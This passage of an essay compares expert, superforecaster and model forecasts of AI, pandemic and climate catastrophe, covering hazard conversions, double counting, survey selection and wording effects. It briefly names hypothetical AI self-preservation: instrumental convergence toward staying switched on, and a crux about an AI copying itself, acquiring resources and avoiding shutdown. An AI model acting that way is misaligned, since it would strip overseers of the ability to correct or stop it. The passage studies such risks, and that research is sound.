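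Skipping the first step can make the later ones misleading. In the MIT Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 18 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe over five years, and 10% over five years is equivalent to about 2.1% a year. That is about ten times the annual figure for LEAP's experts under rapid progress, but LEAP's death threshold was about 800 times higher.

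Even forecasts that use the same label, such as "existential catastrophe", can cover different outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports estimates from 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group, all domain experts, gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The project's definition covered only extinction or a lasting collapse of the population or economy. Ord's would also include a permanent AI takeover of a rich and populated world, so both groups' figures could be higher under his definition.

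Conditional estimates also need care, because they can change with the condition. In the XPT's follow-up survey, the experts' median for extinction by 2100 was 6% if AGI arrived by 2070, but 3% if "transformative AI" did. The survey defined transformative AI as world output growing by more than 15% in a year. The superforecasters gave 1% for both. The AGI question, as Hadshar quotes it, also didn't require AI to cause the extinction. The superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause was already 1%, so some of the rise from 0.225% without the AGI assumption to 1% with it may come from the question's wording.

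LEAP's experts also made forecasts without assuming anything about AI progress. Their medians for an AI catastrophe were 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). These are the figures to compare with the XPT's. Comparing them with the medians for the slow and rapid scenarios also suggests how likely the experts thought rapid progress was. If those scenarios were the only two possibilities, the 2050 figures would imply a 25% chance of rapid progress and the 2100 figures 38%. These two percentages should be the same, so the method gives only a rough estimate.

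### Annual hazard

The annual hazard is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of p₁ by the year t₁ and p₂ by a later year t₂. If the hazard is constant between those dates, it is:

h = ln[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₂)]/(t₂ − t₁)

Here 1 − p₁ is the chance of reaching t₁ without the event, and 1 − p₂ is the chance of reaching t₂ without it. The XPT's AI experts put extinction from AI at 1.1% by 2050 and 3% by 2100, so their hazard between those dates is ln(0.989/0.97)/50, or about 0.039% a year. When both probabilities are this small, subtraction gives almost the same answer, since (3% − 1.1%)/50 = 0.038% a year.

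The table applies the formula to several sets of medians. Catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The first column covers the time from when the forecasters answered to the end of 2030, about eight years for the XPT and four and a half for LEAP.

| Forecast | Up to 2030 | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI, XPT experts | 0.0025% | 0.054% | 0.039% |
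| Extinction from AI, XPT superforecasters | 0.00001% | 0.0015% | 0.007% |
| AI catastrophe, XPT experts | 0.044% | 0.24% | 0.15% |
| AI catastrophe, XPT superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.036% | 0.028% |
| Nuclear catastrophe, XPT superforecasters | 0.063% | 0.067% | 0.045% |
| AI catastrophe, LEAP experts, rapid progress | 0.22% | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| AI catastrophe, LEAP experts, slow progress | 0.018% | 0.046% | 0.020% |

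The experts' estimates put the annual risk of extinction from AI highest between 2030 and 2050, while the superforecasters' estimates make it nearly five times as high after 2050 as in the twenty years before. The experts' pattern is much less robust. Only 29 experts answered, and if their median for 2050 had been 0.8% instead of 1.1%, their annual risk would also have been higher after 2050. The superforecasters' median for 2050 would have had to be almost four times as high to reverse their pattern.

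The follow-up survey also asked about 2200. Assuming AGI by 2070, the superforecasters' median for extinction was 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, while the experts' was 6% and 7%. Between those dates, the superforecasters' hazard is 0.02% a year, about twice the experts'. The superforecasters may think AI is safer than the experts do, but they also seem to expect any extinction to come later.

The superforecasters' hazard for an AI catastrophe falls slightly after 2050, while their hazard for extinction rises. Dividing the extinction hazard by the catastrophe hazard suggests that they gave an AI catastrophe before 2050 about a 4% chance of killing everyone, and a later one about 25%. The experts' figures are 23% and 25%. The two groups therefore seem to agree on how likely an AI catastrophe after 2050 would be to end in extinction, though they disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe.

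The superforecasters' hazard for nuclear catastrophe stays roughly flat until 2050 and then falls by a third, which makes sense for weapons that have existed for decades. Under rapid progress, LEAP's hazard for AI is also flat until 2050, because very capable AI exists by 2030 in that scenario. It then halves, which may be because the experts expect people to learn to control AI, or because they chose round numbers. If the hazard had stayed constant after 2030, their forecast for 2100 would have been about 14% instead of 10%.

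Each of these hazards is calculated from the median answers for 2050 and 2100, which may come from different people, so it may not match any single forecaster's view. Suppose three forecasters give 0.1%, 1% and 3% by 2050, and 9%, 2% and 4% by 2100, in the same order. The medians are 1% and 4%, which give a hazard of 0.06% a year between 2050 and 2100. The forecasters' own hazards are 0.19%, 0.02% and 0.02%. A researcher who has the individual answers should calculate each person's hazard first and then take the median, which here is 0.02%.

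### Moving a forecast to another date

Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics covers the period to 2120, while most other forecasts stop at 2100. A 1 in 30 chance over a century is equivalent to a constant annual hazard of −ln(1 − 1/30)/100, or 0.034%. Over the 80 years from 2020 to 2100, the probability is 1 − e^(−0.00034 × 80), or about 2.7%. The same conversion lowers his estimate for AI from 10% to 8.1% and his estimate for climate change from 0.1% to 0.08%.

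The conversion assumes that the annual risk is the same in 2025 as in 2115. Ord doesn't say that, and it is unlikely for a technology that is still developing. If the annual risk instead started at zero in 2020 and rose steadily, his estimate would imply a 2.1% risk by 2100, not far from the 2.7% implied by a constant annual risk. The assumption matters much more for 2050, when a constant annual risk gives 1% and a rising one gives 0.3%.

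The XPT shows how large the error can be, because its forecasters gave estimates for all three dates. If we assume a constant hazard, the superforecasters' 4% for nuclear catastrophe by 2100 converts to 0.42% by 2030, close to their actual median of 0.5%. But their 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100 converts to 0.039% by 2030, almost 400 times their actual median of 0.0001%. The assumption is reasonable for dangers that already exist but very poor for those that forecasters think are still to come.

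The conversion can also fail when a forecast is extended forwards. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is about 1.05% a year. At that rate, the risk of extinction by 2100 would be 54%, but Hubinger gave no such forecast and may expect the danger to pass or get worse. Other figures can't be converted because they have no end date. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton calling 10% "not unreasonable" without a date, and the AI Impacts question with a median answer of 10% doesn't set one either.

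In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2023) calculated annual risks from the XPT's forecasts of an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity. The superforecasters' forecasts implied a risk of 0.06% a year for 2030–2050 and 0.05% a year afterwards. The experts' forecasts implied 0.35% a year, falling to 0.05%, over the same periods. Taken at face value, these figures mean the two groups disagreed only about the years before 2050.

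Some of that agreement reflects other events that could happen first. AI could wipe out humanity before a pathogen does, or transform the world in ways that may bring much better defences. Clancy estimated what the forecasts would be without AI-caused extinction, economic growth above 15% a year or extinction from other non-biological causes. The experts' probability by 2100 rose from 10.25% to 14.62%, and their hazard after 2050 rose from 0.05% to 0.13%. The superforecasters' hazard stayed at 0.05%. Clancy treats the changes over time as weak evidence because the tournament included only 14 biosecurity experts.

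Clancy also estimated from the experts' forecasts that the annual risk of extinction would be about 0.023% once technology makes such pathogens possible. Spreading the experts' 1% evenly over the years from 2022 to 2100 gives only 0.013% a year. This understates the risk in the later years because it averages in years before the danger begins.

### What counts as which risk

If someone designs a pathogen with an AI's help, the resulting deaths can count toward AI risk, pandemic risk or both. The XPT had separate questions on AI and pandemics, but Hadshar reports that forecasters explaining their AI estimates mentioned AI developing pathogens and starting nuclear wars. LEAP's question covered catastrophes that AI directly causes, so forecasters could disagree about whether to count an attack by a terrorist who got laboratory advice from a chatbot.

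Suppose three forecasters all put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 15%. They agree that 6 percentage points of this come from AI without any pathogen, 4 from pathogens designed with AI, 1 from other engineered pathogens and 4 from everything else.

| Where the AI-designed pathogens go | AI risk | Engineered pandemic risk | AI's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under AI | 10% | 1% | 67% |
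| Under pandemics | 6% | 5% | 40% |
| Under both | 10% | 5% | 67% |

The three forecasters expect the same things, yet their figures for pandemics differ by a factor of five. A reader who added the third forecaster's risks would get 10% + 5% + 4% = 19%, which is too high because it counts the AI-designed pathogens twice. The correct formula is P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B), but forecasters almost never publish P(A and B). The MIT Delphi researchers warn against combining their 24 risks into one figure for this reason (GlobeNewswire, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI*, 2026).

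LEAP's median expert attributed 67% of catastrophic risk to AI under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated this share for each person, which avoids comparing medians that come from different people. But forecasters who gave AI a high share saw it as part of every route to catastrophe, while those who gave it a low share treated the other routes as separate. The 67% therefore reflects how experts classify disasters as well as how dangerous they think AI is.

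The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study of AI and epidemics avoids this choice because its experts estimated how much the risk would change. They put the annual risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched top virologists on a test, so about four-fifths of the higher risk would be due to AI. The share could be larger, since the 0.3% already allowed for some chance that AI would reach that level. Adding a pandemic forecast to an AI forecast could therefore count most of the pandemic risk twice.

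The risk from climate change is more likely to be counted under other causes. Halstead's upper figure for the indirect risk, mainly through war, is 100 times his upper figure for direct extinction. On those numbers, a survey that counts such wars under "nuclear" could leave 99% of the risk from climate change out of its climate estimate. Kemp and colleagues' latent risk, that a hotter world would recover less well from some other disaster, is even harder to assign to one cause.

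A question about catastrophe from any cause is the best source for a total, because it avoids the overlap between estimates for separate causes. LEAP's experts put the chance of such a catastrophe at 4.2% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, while the XPT's experts put it at 20% by 2100.

### The three risks in one table

The table lists each outcome separately and leaves a cell empty where the source gives no forecast for that date. Ord's figures assume a constant hazard. The row for AI models shows the median forecast of four leading models on a dashboard on 10 September 2026. The models make new forecasts every week, and in October Harford gave their 2050 figure as less than 5%.

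| Risk | Outcome | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Over 10% dead within five years | XPT experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI | Over 10% dead within five years | XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI | Over 10% dead within five years | LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AI | Over 10% dead within five years | LEAP experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
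| AI | At least 10% dead | AI models, 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| AI | At least 10% dead | Metaculus, about 2023 | | | About 10% |
| AI | Extinction | XPT experts, 2022 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI | Extinction | XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | AI safety leaders, 2026 | | | 25% |
| AI | Existential catastrophe | Ord, 2020 | | | 8.1% |
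| Engineered pandemic | Over 1% dead within five years | XPT experts, 2022 | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |
| Engineered pandemic | Over 1% dead within five years | XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Engineered pandemic | Over 10% dead within five years | XPT experts, 2022 | | | 3% |
| Engineered pandemic | Over 10% dead within five years | XPT superforecasters, 2022 | | | 0.8% |
| Engineered pandemic | At least 10% dead | Metaculus, about 2023 | | | About 10% |
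| Engineered pandemic | Extinction | XPT experts, 2022 | | | 1% |
| Engineered pandemic | Extinction | XPT superforecasters, 2022 | | | 0.01% |
| Engineered pandemic | Existential catastrophe | Ord, 2020 | | | 2.7% |
| Climate change | At least 10% dead | Metaculus, about 2023 | | | 1.6% |
| Climate change | Extinction | | | | |
| Climate change | Existential catastrophe | Ord, 2020 | | | 0.08% |

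Only Ord and Metaculus rate all three risks on the same terms, and neither gives a figure for 2030 or 2050. Samotsvety provides the main comparison of all three over a shorter period, but it runs to 2034 and concerns a million deaths in a year. So a government has no set of forecasts for judging which of the three is most likely to kill a tenth of humanity by 2050.

For engineered pandemics, forecasts for the early dates are missing only for the larger disasters, and filling the gaps means guessing how the risk is spread over time. Assuming a constant hazard, the experts' 1% chance of extinction by 2100 implies about 0.36% by 2050. If the risk instead followed the same pattern over time as their forecasts of a pandemic killing 1% of humanity, the 2050 figure would be about 0.77%. For the superforecasters, both methods give about 0.004%.

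The climate rows have no entries before 2100, and the one for extinction is empty. Halstead's extinction estimate covers all future time, so it doesn't fit in a table organised by date. The low figures for climate change are therefore based on far fewer forecasts than the low figures superforecasters give for AI.

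## Why the experts disagree

Forecasters can disagree widely even when they are predicting the same outcome, by the same date and under the same condition. In the XPT, everyone answered the same questions in the same months, but the median AI expert's probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was eight times the median superforecaster's. Forecasts within each group differed by far more than that.

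### How far apart the answers are

The tournament's individual answers, published by the Forecasting Research Institute, show that a forecaster's group is a poor guide to that forecaster's answer. Among the 88 superforecasters, the highest probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest, excluding answers of exactly zero. Most of the 29 AI experts gave probabilities between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty, and two gave much lower ones. The 15 specialists in extinction risk generally agreed most closely, but even their answers differed by a factor of ten to a hundred.

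The highest and lowest answers depend on one or two unusual people, so the interquartile range is a steadier measure of disagreement. With the answers listed from lowest to highest, it is the distance between the answer a quarter of the way up and the answer three-quarters of the way up. For very small probabilities, it helps to take the base-ten logarithm of each answer first. If those two answers are 0.001% (10⁻⁵) and 1% (10⁻²), their logarithms are −5 and −2, and the logarithmic interquartile range is 3. Each unit is a factor of ten, so the higher answer is 1,000 times the lower.

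The logarithmic and ordinary ranges can point in opposite directions, as these invented answers show.

| Question | Lower quartile | Upper quartile | Ordinary range | Logarithmic range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.00001% | 0.01% | 0.01 percentage points | 3 (1,000-fold) |
| Extinction by 2100 | 1% | 30% | 29 percentage points | 1.5 (30-fold) |

The XPT's forecasts for AI follow this pattern. Nearly everyone thought extinction by 2030 was very unlikely, but the AI experts' answers for that date spanned about ten orders of magnitude, far more than their answers for 2100. The ratio of the experts' median to the superforecasters' also shrinks with time, from 200 for 2030 to 37 for 2050 and 8 for 2100, while the difference in percentage points grows from 0.02 for 2030 to 2.6 for 2100.

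Which measure matters depends on the decision. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, gave an example to Rodriguez and Harris in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). A government that wants to keep the risk of an AI catastrophe below 5% would need to act if it accepted the experts' forecast of 12%, but not if it accepted the superforecasters' 2%, so the percentages matter more than the ratio between them.

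The superforecasters' answers also varied more for AI than for nuclear war. Scott Alexander noticed a similar contrast when he reviewed the tournament on Astral Codex Ten. Experts and superforecasters gave similar forecasts where there were good past data, as with global warming or how often the World Health Organization declares an emergency, but they disagreed about events that have never happened. The gap is therefore unlikely to come from one side being worse at forecasting in general.

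### Who takes part

A study's median forecast depends on which experts agree to take part. Suppose a fifth of the specialists in a field put a risk at 20% and the rest put it at 1%. The median for the whole field is 1%. If the worried specialists are six times as likely to take part, they make up 60% of the participants, and the study's median is 20%.

Selection could matter in the XPT because 42% of its experts, but few superforecasters, had attended an effective altruism meetup. In the most extreme case, every expert who had attended one gave a higher number than every expert who hadn't. The median among those who hadn't would then be about the 29th percentile of all the experts' answers. Given how the AI experts' answers were distributed, that would be very roughly 0.5%, close to the superforecasters' 0.38%, so selection could in principle explain most of the gap. The real effect is probably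 much smaller, because the two groups' answers surely overlapped and the 42% covers experts on every risk, not only AI.

Selection may also have made the gap look too small. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that three superforecasters turned down the invitation because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks and that forecasting them would be no fun. The most worried experts may have been too busy working on the dangers to spend 50 hours forecasting them. Karger was less concerned about missing the most worried experts, because the tournament's expert forecasts resemble those in earlier studies. That is only mildly reassuring, since those studies may have attracted the same sort of people.

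It is also unclear how much the experts knew about AI. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament who was more worried about AI than most, wrote that he hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. In a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, he says he knew as much about AI risk as any of the specialists he dealt with, though he met only a small fraction of the participants. If he was right, the gap between the experts' and superforecasters' estimates is a poor measure of how technical knowledge affects forecasts.

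The February 2026 sample of safety leaders, whose median was 25%, is easier to criticise, because people who chose that career were almost certain to give a high number. Still, they have studied the question for a long time, and caring about a danger doesn't make someone wrong about it. But their median mostly reflects the views of people the arguments have persuaded, so it can't show how many well-informed people were not persuaded.

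Researchers who build AI may have the opposite bias. Kestin and Soares mention career choice as a possible reason why these researchers give lower estimates. People who expect AI to kill everyone have good reason to choose other work. Spending twenty years on the technology also gives a researcher good reason to hope it is safe.

None of this explains why the superforecasters disagreed with each other. Few of them had ties to effective altruism, and they all qualified through the same kind of track record, yet their answers spanned eleven orders of magnitude.

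### How the question is put

The largest reported effect of wording comes from the institute's survey of the public. Several hundred people recruited online first answered in percentages. Their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction from AI, each between the superforecasters' median and the experts'. The institute then asked the same people to answer in the form "1 in X" and showed them eight or ten events with known probabilities, such as death by lightning. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the medians fell to 1 in 15 million for any cause and 1 in 30 million for AI. These are 750,000-fold and 600,000-fold drops, respectively.

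The Forecasting Research Institute changed both the format and the examples, so its experiment can't separate their effects. Readers of the institute's announcement disagreed about which mattered more. One argued that people usually see percentages used for elections and other events that could easily happen, and odds used for lotteries. To that reader, 0.1% sounds low and 1 in 1,000 sounds high, although they are the same number. Another suspected that the examples mattered more, and suggested showing some people rare events in percentages and others common events in odds.

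A follow-up supports the second reader. When the institute removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest probability that remained. They seem to have meant "as unlikely as you'll let me say", with no number in mind. If so, their 1 in 30 million measures what they believed no better than their 2% does.

Examples can also make people more accurate. During the interview, Karger asked the host for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting. The host first guessed below one in a million. After hearing that the chance for lightning is about 1 in 300,000, the host raised the guess to 1 in 70,000. Karger said the answer was around 1 in 50,000. The institute can check answers about bee stings, and Karger hopes such questions will show which way of asking works best for very small probabilities. Extinction has no past rate to check answers against, so a method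 that works for stings may not work for extinction.

Experts and superforecasters may be less suggestible than the public, as a member of the institute's staff argued, but even a much smaller effect could change their forecasts greatly. If the new format cut the superforecasters' forecast for AI by a factor of 1,000 instead of 600,000, their 0.38% would become about 1 in 260,000. As of September 2024, the institute hadn't tested the new format on either group. But both groups answered the tournament's questions in the same format, so the format can explain the gap between them only if it affected one group more than the other.

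Even people who deal with risk professionally can give numbers that seem at odds with their words. Karger recalled a podcast on which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, was asked for the chance that AI causes human extinction. Khan said she was optimistic, then put the chance at about 15%, five times the median of the tournament's AI experts.

Sometimes forecasts are reported incorrectly. LEAP's first survey, in 2025, described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI and asked what percentage of the panel would choose each, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for rapid progress was 23% of the panel, but the institute at first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

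LEAP's 23% for rapid progress is the share of panellists that the average expert expected to choose the rapid scenario. The institute corrected its report to say so in December 2025, after critics pointed out that a share of votes isn't a probability. Suppose one forecaster is sure that progress will be moderate and that 23% of the panel will nonetheless call it rapid. Another sees a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that the whole panel calls it rapid, and a 77% chance that nobody does. Both might answer 23%, but the first thinks truly rapid progress won't happen. Similarly, a candidate expected to get 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning an election. Anyone combining LEAP's forecasts for slow and rapid progress should therefore not use the 23% as the probability of rapid progress.

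The panel also disagreed about what the scenarios meant. Critics objected that the slow scenario described a very capable AI, able to do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Forecasters who expected less, they said, had no scenario that matched their view. One of the researchers replied that the question asked only for the best match, and that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Two forecasters could therefore choose the same scenario while expecting AI with very different abilities.

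### How much the experts know about the arguments

Some researchers suspect that sceptical experts haven't come across the case for worrying. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people, mostly academics, with graduate training, publications or work experience in machine learning. They rated how well they knew several ideas from AI safety and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

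Many of the experts surveyed didn't know key terms in the debate about AI risk. Only 21% knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. The term refers to the tendency of agents with different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. This tendency is central to most arguments that AI could escape human control. Only 23% knew "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than people) at least fairly well.

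People who knew these ideas were more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of those who were not. Answers to the nine statements were also related, in that experts who saw future AI as a tool without goals of its own tended to think that people could switch it off and that others exaggerate the risk of catastrophe. A contrasting view is that advanced AI is an agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself.

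Field concludes that some scepticism about AI risk may come from unfamiliarity with AI safety, but the cause could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about AI safety. About 9% of the sample were safety researchers, who know the terms and worry about the risk, and most of them came through the fellowship programme that funded the survey. Even with them included, the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that the risks are overstated was only 0.23, or about 5% of the variation in that answer. Only a tenth of the people invited took part, so interest in the subject may have influenced who replied.

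In a small experiment within the survey, participants read one of four passages, chosen at random, then rated the statements again. Three passages warned about dangerous technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news story about AI that didn't mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the data were too weak to show any effect from the reading. A short passage is a poor substitute for years of reading, so this is only modest evidence against Field's explanation.

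An hour of argument changed estimates more at the Harvard event that Kestin and Soares studied. The average estimate rose by 12 percentage points among people who had heard a little about the case for existential risk, but by only three among those who had heard a great deal. Newcomers also became more confident. Before the event, there was no clear link between people's estimates and their familiarity with the arguments, though the better-informed should have given higher estimates if knowing the arguments were what separates worried people from sceptics. That may be because people who dismiss the idea don't attend such events.

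Together with Field's results, this suggests that hearing the arguments for the first time can change a person's estimate, and that further exposure has much less effect. Unfamiliarity with the arguments could therefore explain part of the spread in a broad survey of AI researchers, but not much of the disagreement among people who have already debated the subject for weeks.

### What weeks of debate didn't settle

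In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration on AI risk between 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in effective altruism recommended the concerned experts. For eight weeks the two groups read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for the questions that divided them. The table gives each group's median.

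| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| AI that beats people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work, by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

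The concerned group's median fell by about a fifth and the sceptics' rose by about a fifth, which reduced the ratio between them from 250 to 167. Many participants didn't attribute even these changes to the debate.

The XPT had produced a similar result with more people. In their first private forecasts, its AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 6% and its superforecasters put it at 0.5%. Their final forecasts were 3% and 0.38%, so the ratio between the two groups fell only from 12 to about 8. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that some of the arguments stalled when an expert cited Ord's book and a superforecaster replied that this was one philosopher's opinion. McCluskey complained that the organisers spread the discussion over 59 questions when a few central ones needed most of the time.

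The smaller project fixed several of these problems, and afterwards each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the remaining disagreement. Longer debate might still help, but up to 100 hours had not produced agreement, and Karger saw no sign that 1,000 hours would have.

The institute had hoped to find cruxes, questions with answers due by 2030 that would bring the groups together. One of the best asked whether METR or a similar testing group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, and said it would raise their estimate of existential risk from 0.1% to 1%. For their forecasts to be consistent, their estimate if it doesn't happen must be x, where:

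0.1% = (0.01 × 1%) + (0.99 × x)

This makes x about 0.09%. The sceptics would change their minds a great deal if METR found such abilities, but they were almost sure it wouldn't, so they expected their views to change very little. A concerned participant would become less worried if 2030 came without such a finding. Even so, the institute calculated that resolving one of the best cruxes would on average close only 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between a typical pair of participants.

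Many popular topics made poor cruxes, including AI's effect on the economy over the next few years and progress in many of its abilities. The sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and cases of AI seeking power. The concerned group cared more about whether researchers were learning to control AI's goals, and about whether major powers would go to war, which could set off a race to build stronger systems. An answer that settled one group's main doubt would often not change the other group's view.

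The two groups disagreed mostly about the longer run. Both thought AI would almost certainly overtake people at most mental work this century, but the sceptics expected humans to stay in charge for another four centuries. The sceptics also doubted that AI systems would often develop goals that lead to extinction, thought killing everyone would remain hard even for an advanced AI, and had more faith in society's response.

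The two groups' forecasts for the next 1,000 years look close, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the other group. Karger took this as a sign that the sceptics see a real danger but mainly expect it later. However, the forecasts agree partly because the 1,000-year question also counted large falls in population and very low wellbeing. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over the period, it would imply about a 2.7% chance by 2100, more than 20 times the 0.12% they gave for existential catastrophe. So they must expect either that the danger will grow a great deal after 2100 or that most of the bad outcomes will fall short of an existential catastrophe, but the medians don't show which.

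The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, so they considered a rapid end to humanity improbable. The concerned group started from what happened to other species, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. They were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems first.

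Readers of the report disagreed about whether this is a difference in worldview. One pointed out that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, because the historical record supports the opposite view. Another answered that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one's failure to convince people with good forecasting records is strong evidence against it. A third asked whether the concerned group trusts such arguments on every subject or only on AI, where they may be attached to the conclusion. The XPT's forecasts for different risks are correlated, which helps somewhat with that question because it suggests that part of the disagreement is about how fragile the world is in general.

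Karger and colleagues suggest that experts also disagree because people look for evidence that confirms what they think, and do so more freely when nobody will be able to prove them wrong for decades. Two findings from the XPT fit this explanation. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried others were. The first finding could also arise without this bias, a possibility Karger raised in the interview. People who disagree completely about 2100 can sincerely agree about 2025, because a curve that will shoot upwards and one that will stay flat look much alike at the start.

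Alexander deferred to neither group after the tournament. He had previously put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%. When he learned that the medians from 169 people were much lower, he reduced his estimate to between 20% and 25%, and wrote on Astral Codex Ten that he couldn't make himself go lower. This was partly because he had already heard the sceptics' arguments, as McCluskey reported them, and thought them weak.

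### Shared sources

Agreement among forecasts can be as misleading as disagreement. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question about extinction or permanent disempowerment on 6 November 2026. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. When 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question in 2023, the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. Nearly nine in ten of the models' answers named loss of control as the most likely cause.

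This does not amount to 241 independent opinions, because developers train their models on much of the same text, which probably includes the question itself and the published results of expert surveys. 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar authorities. Developers also train models to give measured answers on contested subjects, which may push their answers towards the same moderate number.

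A formula shows how much shared errors matter. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ, then averaging *n* models is only as accurate as averaging this many independent ones:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

If the errors of the 241 models have a correlation of 0.5, the models are worth about two independent ones. Even at a correlation of 0.1, they are worth fewer than ten. Nobody can measure the real correlation, because nobody knows the true probability, but the correlation is unlikely to be small. The narrow range of answers isn't evidence that they are accurate, since an error that every model shares moves all the answers together and leaves the range unchanged.

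Newer models' estimates were closer together than older models' but no higher. More expensive models did give higher estimates, typically 13% for the most expensive and 7% for the cheapest. If price roughly tracks ability, the higher estimates may reflect a better understanding of the danger, or just more exposure to what worried people write. Kauk suggests training models without the published estimates to see whether they still produce the 10% figure. Until someone does that, the figure is best read as a summary of human writing on the subject. The same doubt applies to the AI models' forecasts in the table of the three risks.

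Human forecasters share sources too, though their answers vary much more. The background material for the XPT's question on AI listed seven earlier forecasts, and four of them were 5%. Some participants reasoned from Ord's 10% or used the structure of Carlsmith's argument with their own numbers. In the 2023 project, one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI. That may be sensible, since a peer who changes position has often learned something, but it also means that a dozen people moving in the same direction may be responding to one new argument, or only to each other.

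## How far the forecasts can be tested

In the XPT, the median domain expert gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 1%. If humanity survives to 2100, that will favour the superforecaster's forecast only slightly, because the expert also thought survival was very likely, at 94% compared with the superforecaster's 99%.

Statisticians compare two forecasts with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability one forecaster gave to the actual outcome divided by the probability the other gave it. For a century without an extinction, the ratio here is 0.94 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.95. Someone who had given each forecast a 50% chance of being right would then give the expert's forecast 48.7%. That person would need to see 58 independent centuries without an extinction before the odds reached 20 to 1 against the expert.

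The table does the same calculation for several of the tournament's medians, assuming in each case that the event doesn't happen.

| Event that doesn't happen | Experts' forecast | Superforecasters' forecast | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 6% | 1% | 0.95 |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% | 0.90 |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 5% | 0.73% | 0.96 |
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% | 0.997 |
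| Extinction from AI by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 0.9998 |

Both groups put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2030 below 0.1%, so if we reach 2030 without it happening, we will have learned almost nothing about which group was right.

If AI killed a tenth of humanity by 2030, that would be much stronger evidence than if it did not, and would favour the experts by 35 to 1. But even the experts gave this less than a 1 in 250 chance. By far the most likely outcome is that no such disaster happens, which would not settle whose forecasts were better.

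Researchers usually test probability forecasts by pooling many of them. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time, and a few hundred such forecasts are enough for a fair check. Checking forecasts of 1 in 1,000 takes far more. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who made 1,000 of them would expect one event, but would have a 37% chance of seeing none. If the true rate were only 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing none would be 90%, so seeing none would be weak evidence that the forecaster had overestimated the risk.

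Rejecting a rate of 1 in 1,000 at the usual 5% level would take about 3,000 cases without an event. Measuring the rate to within about a fifth would take around 100,000 cases. Ord's table lists only 11 dangers, and his forecasts for all of them run to 2120.

### Nobody is left to record an extinction

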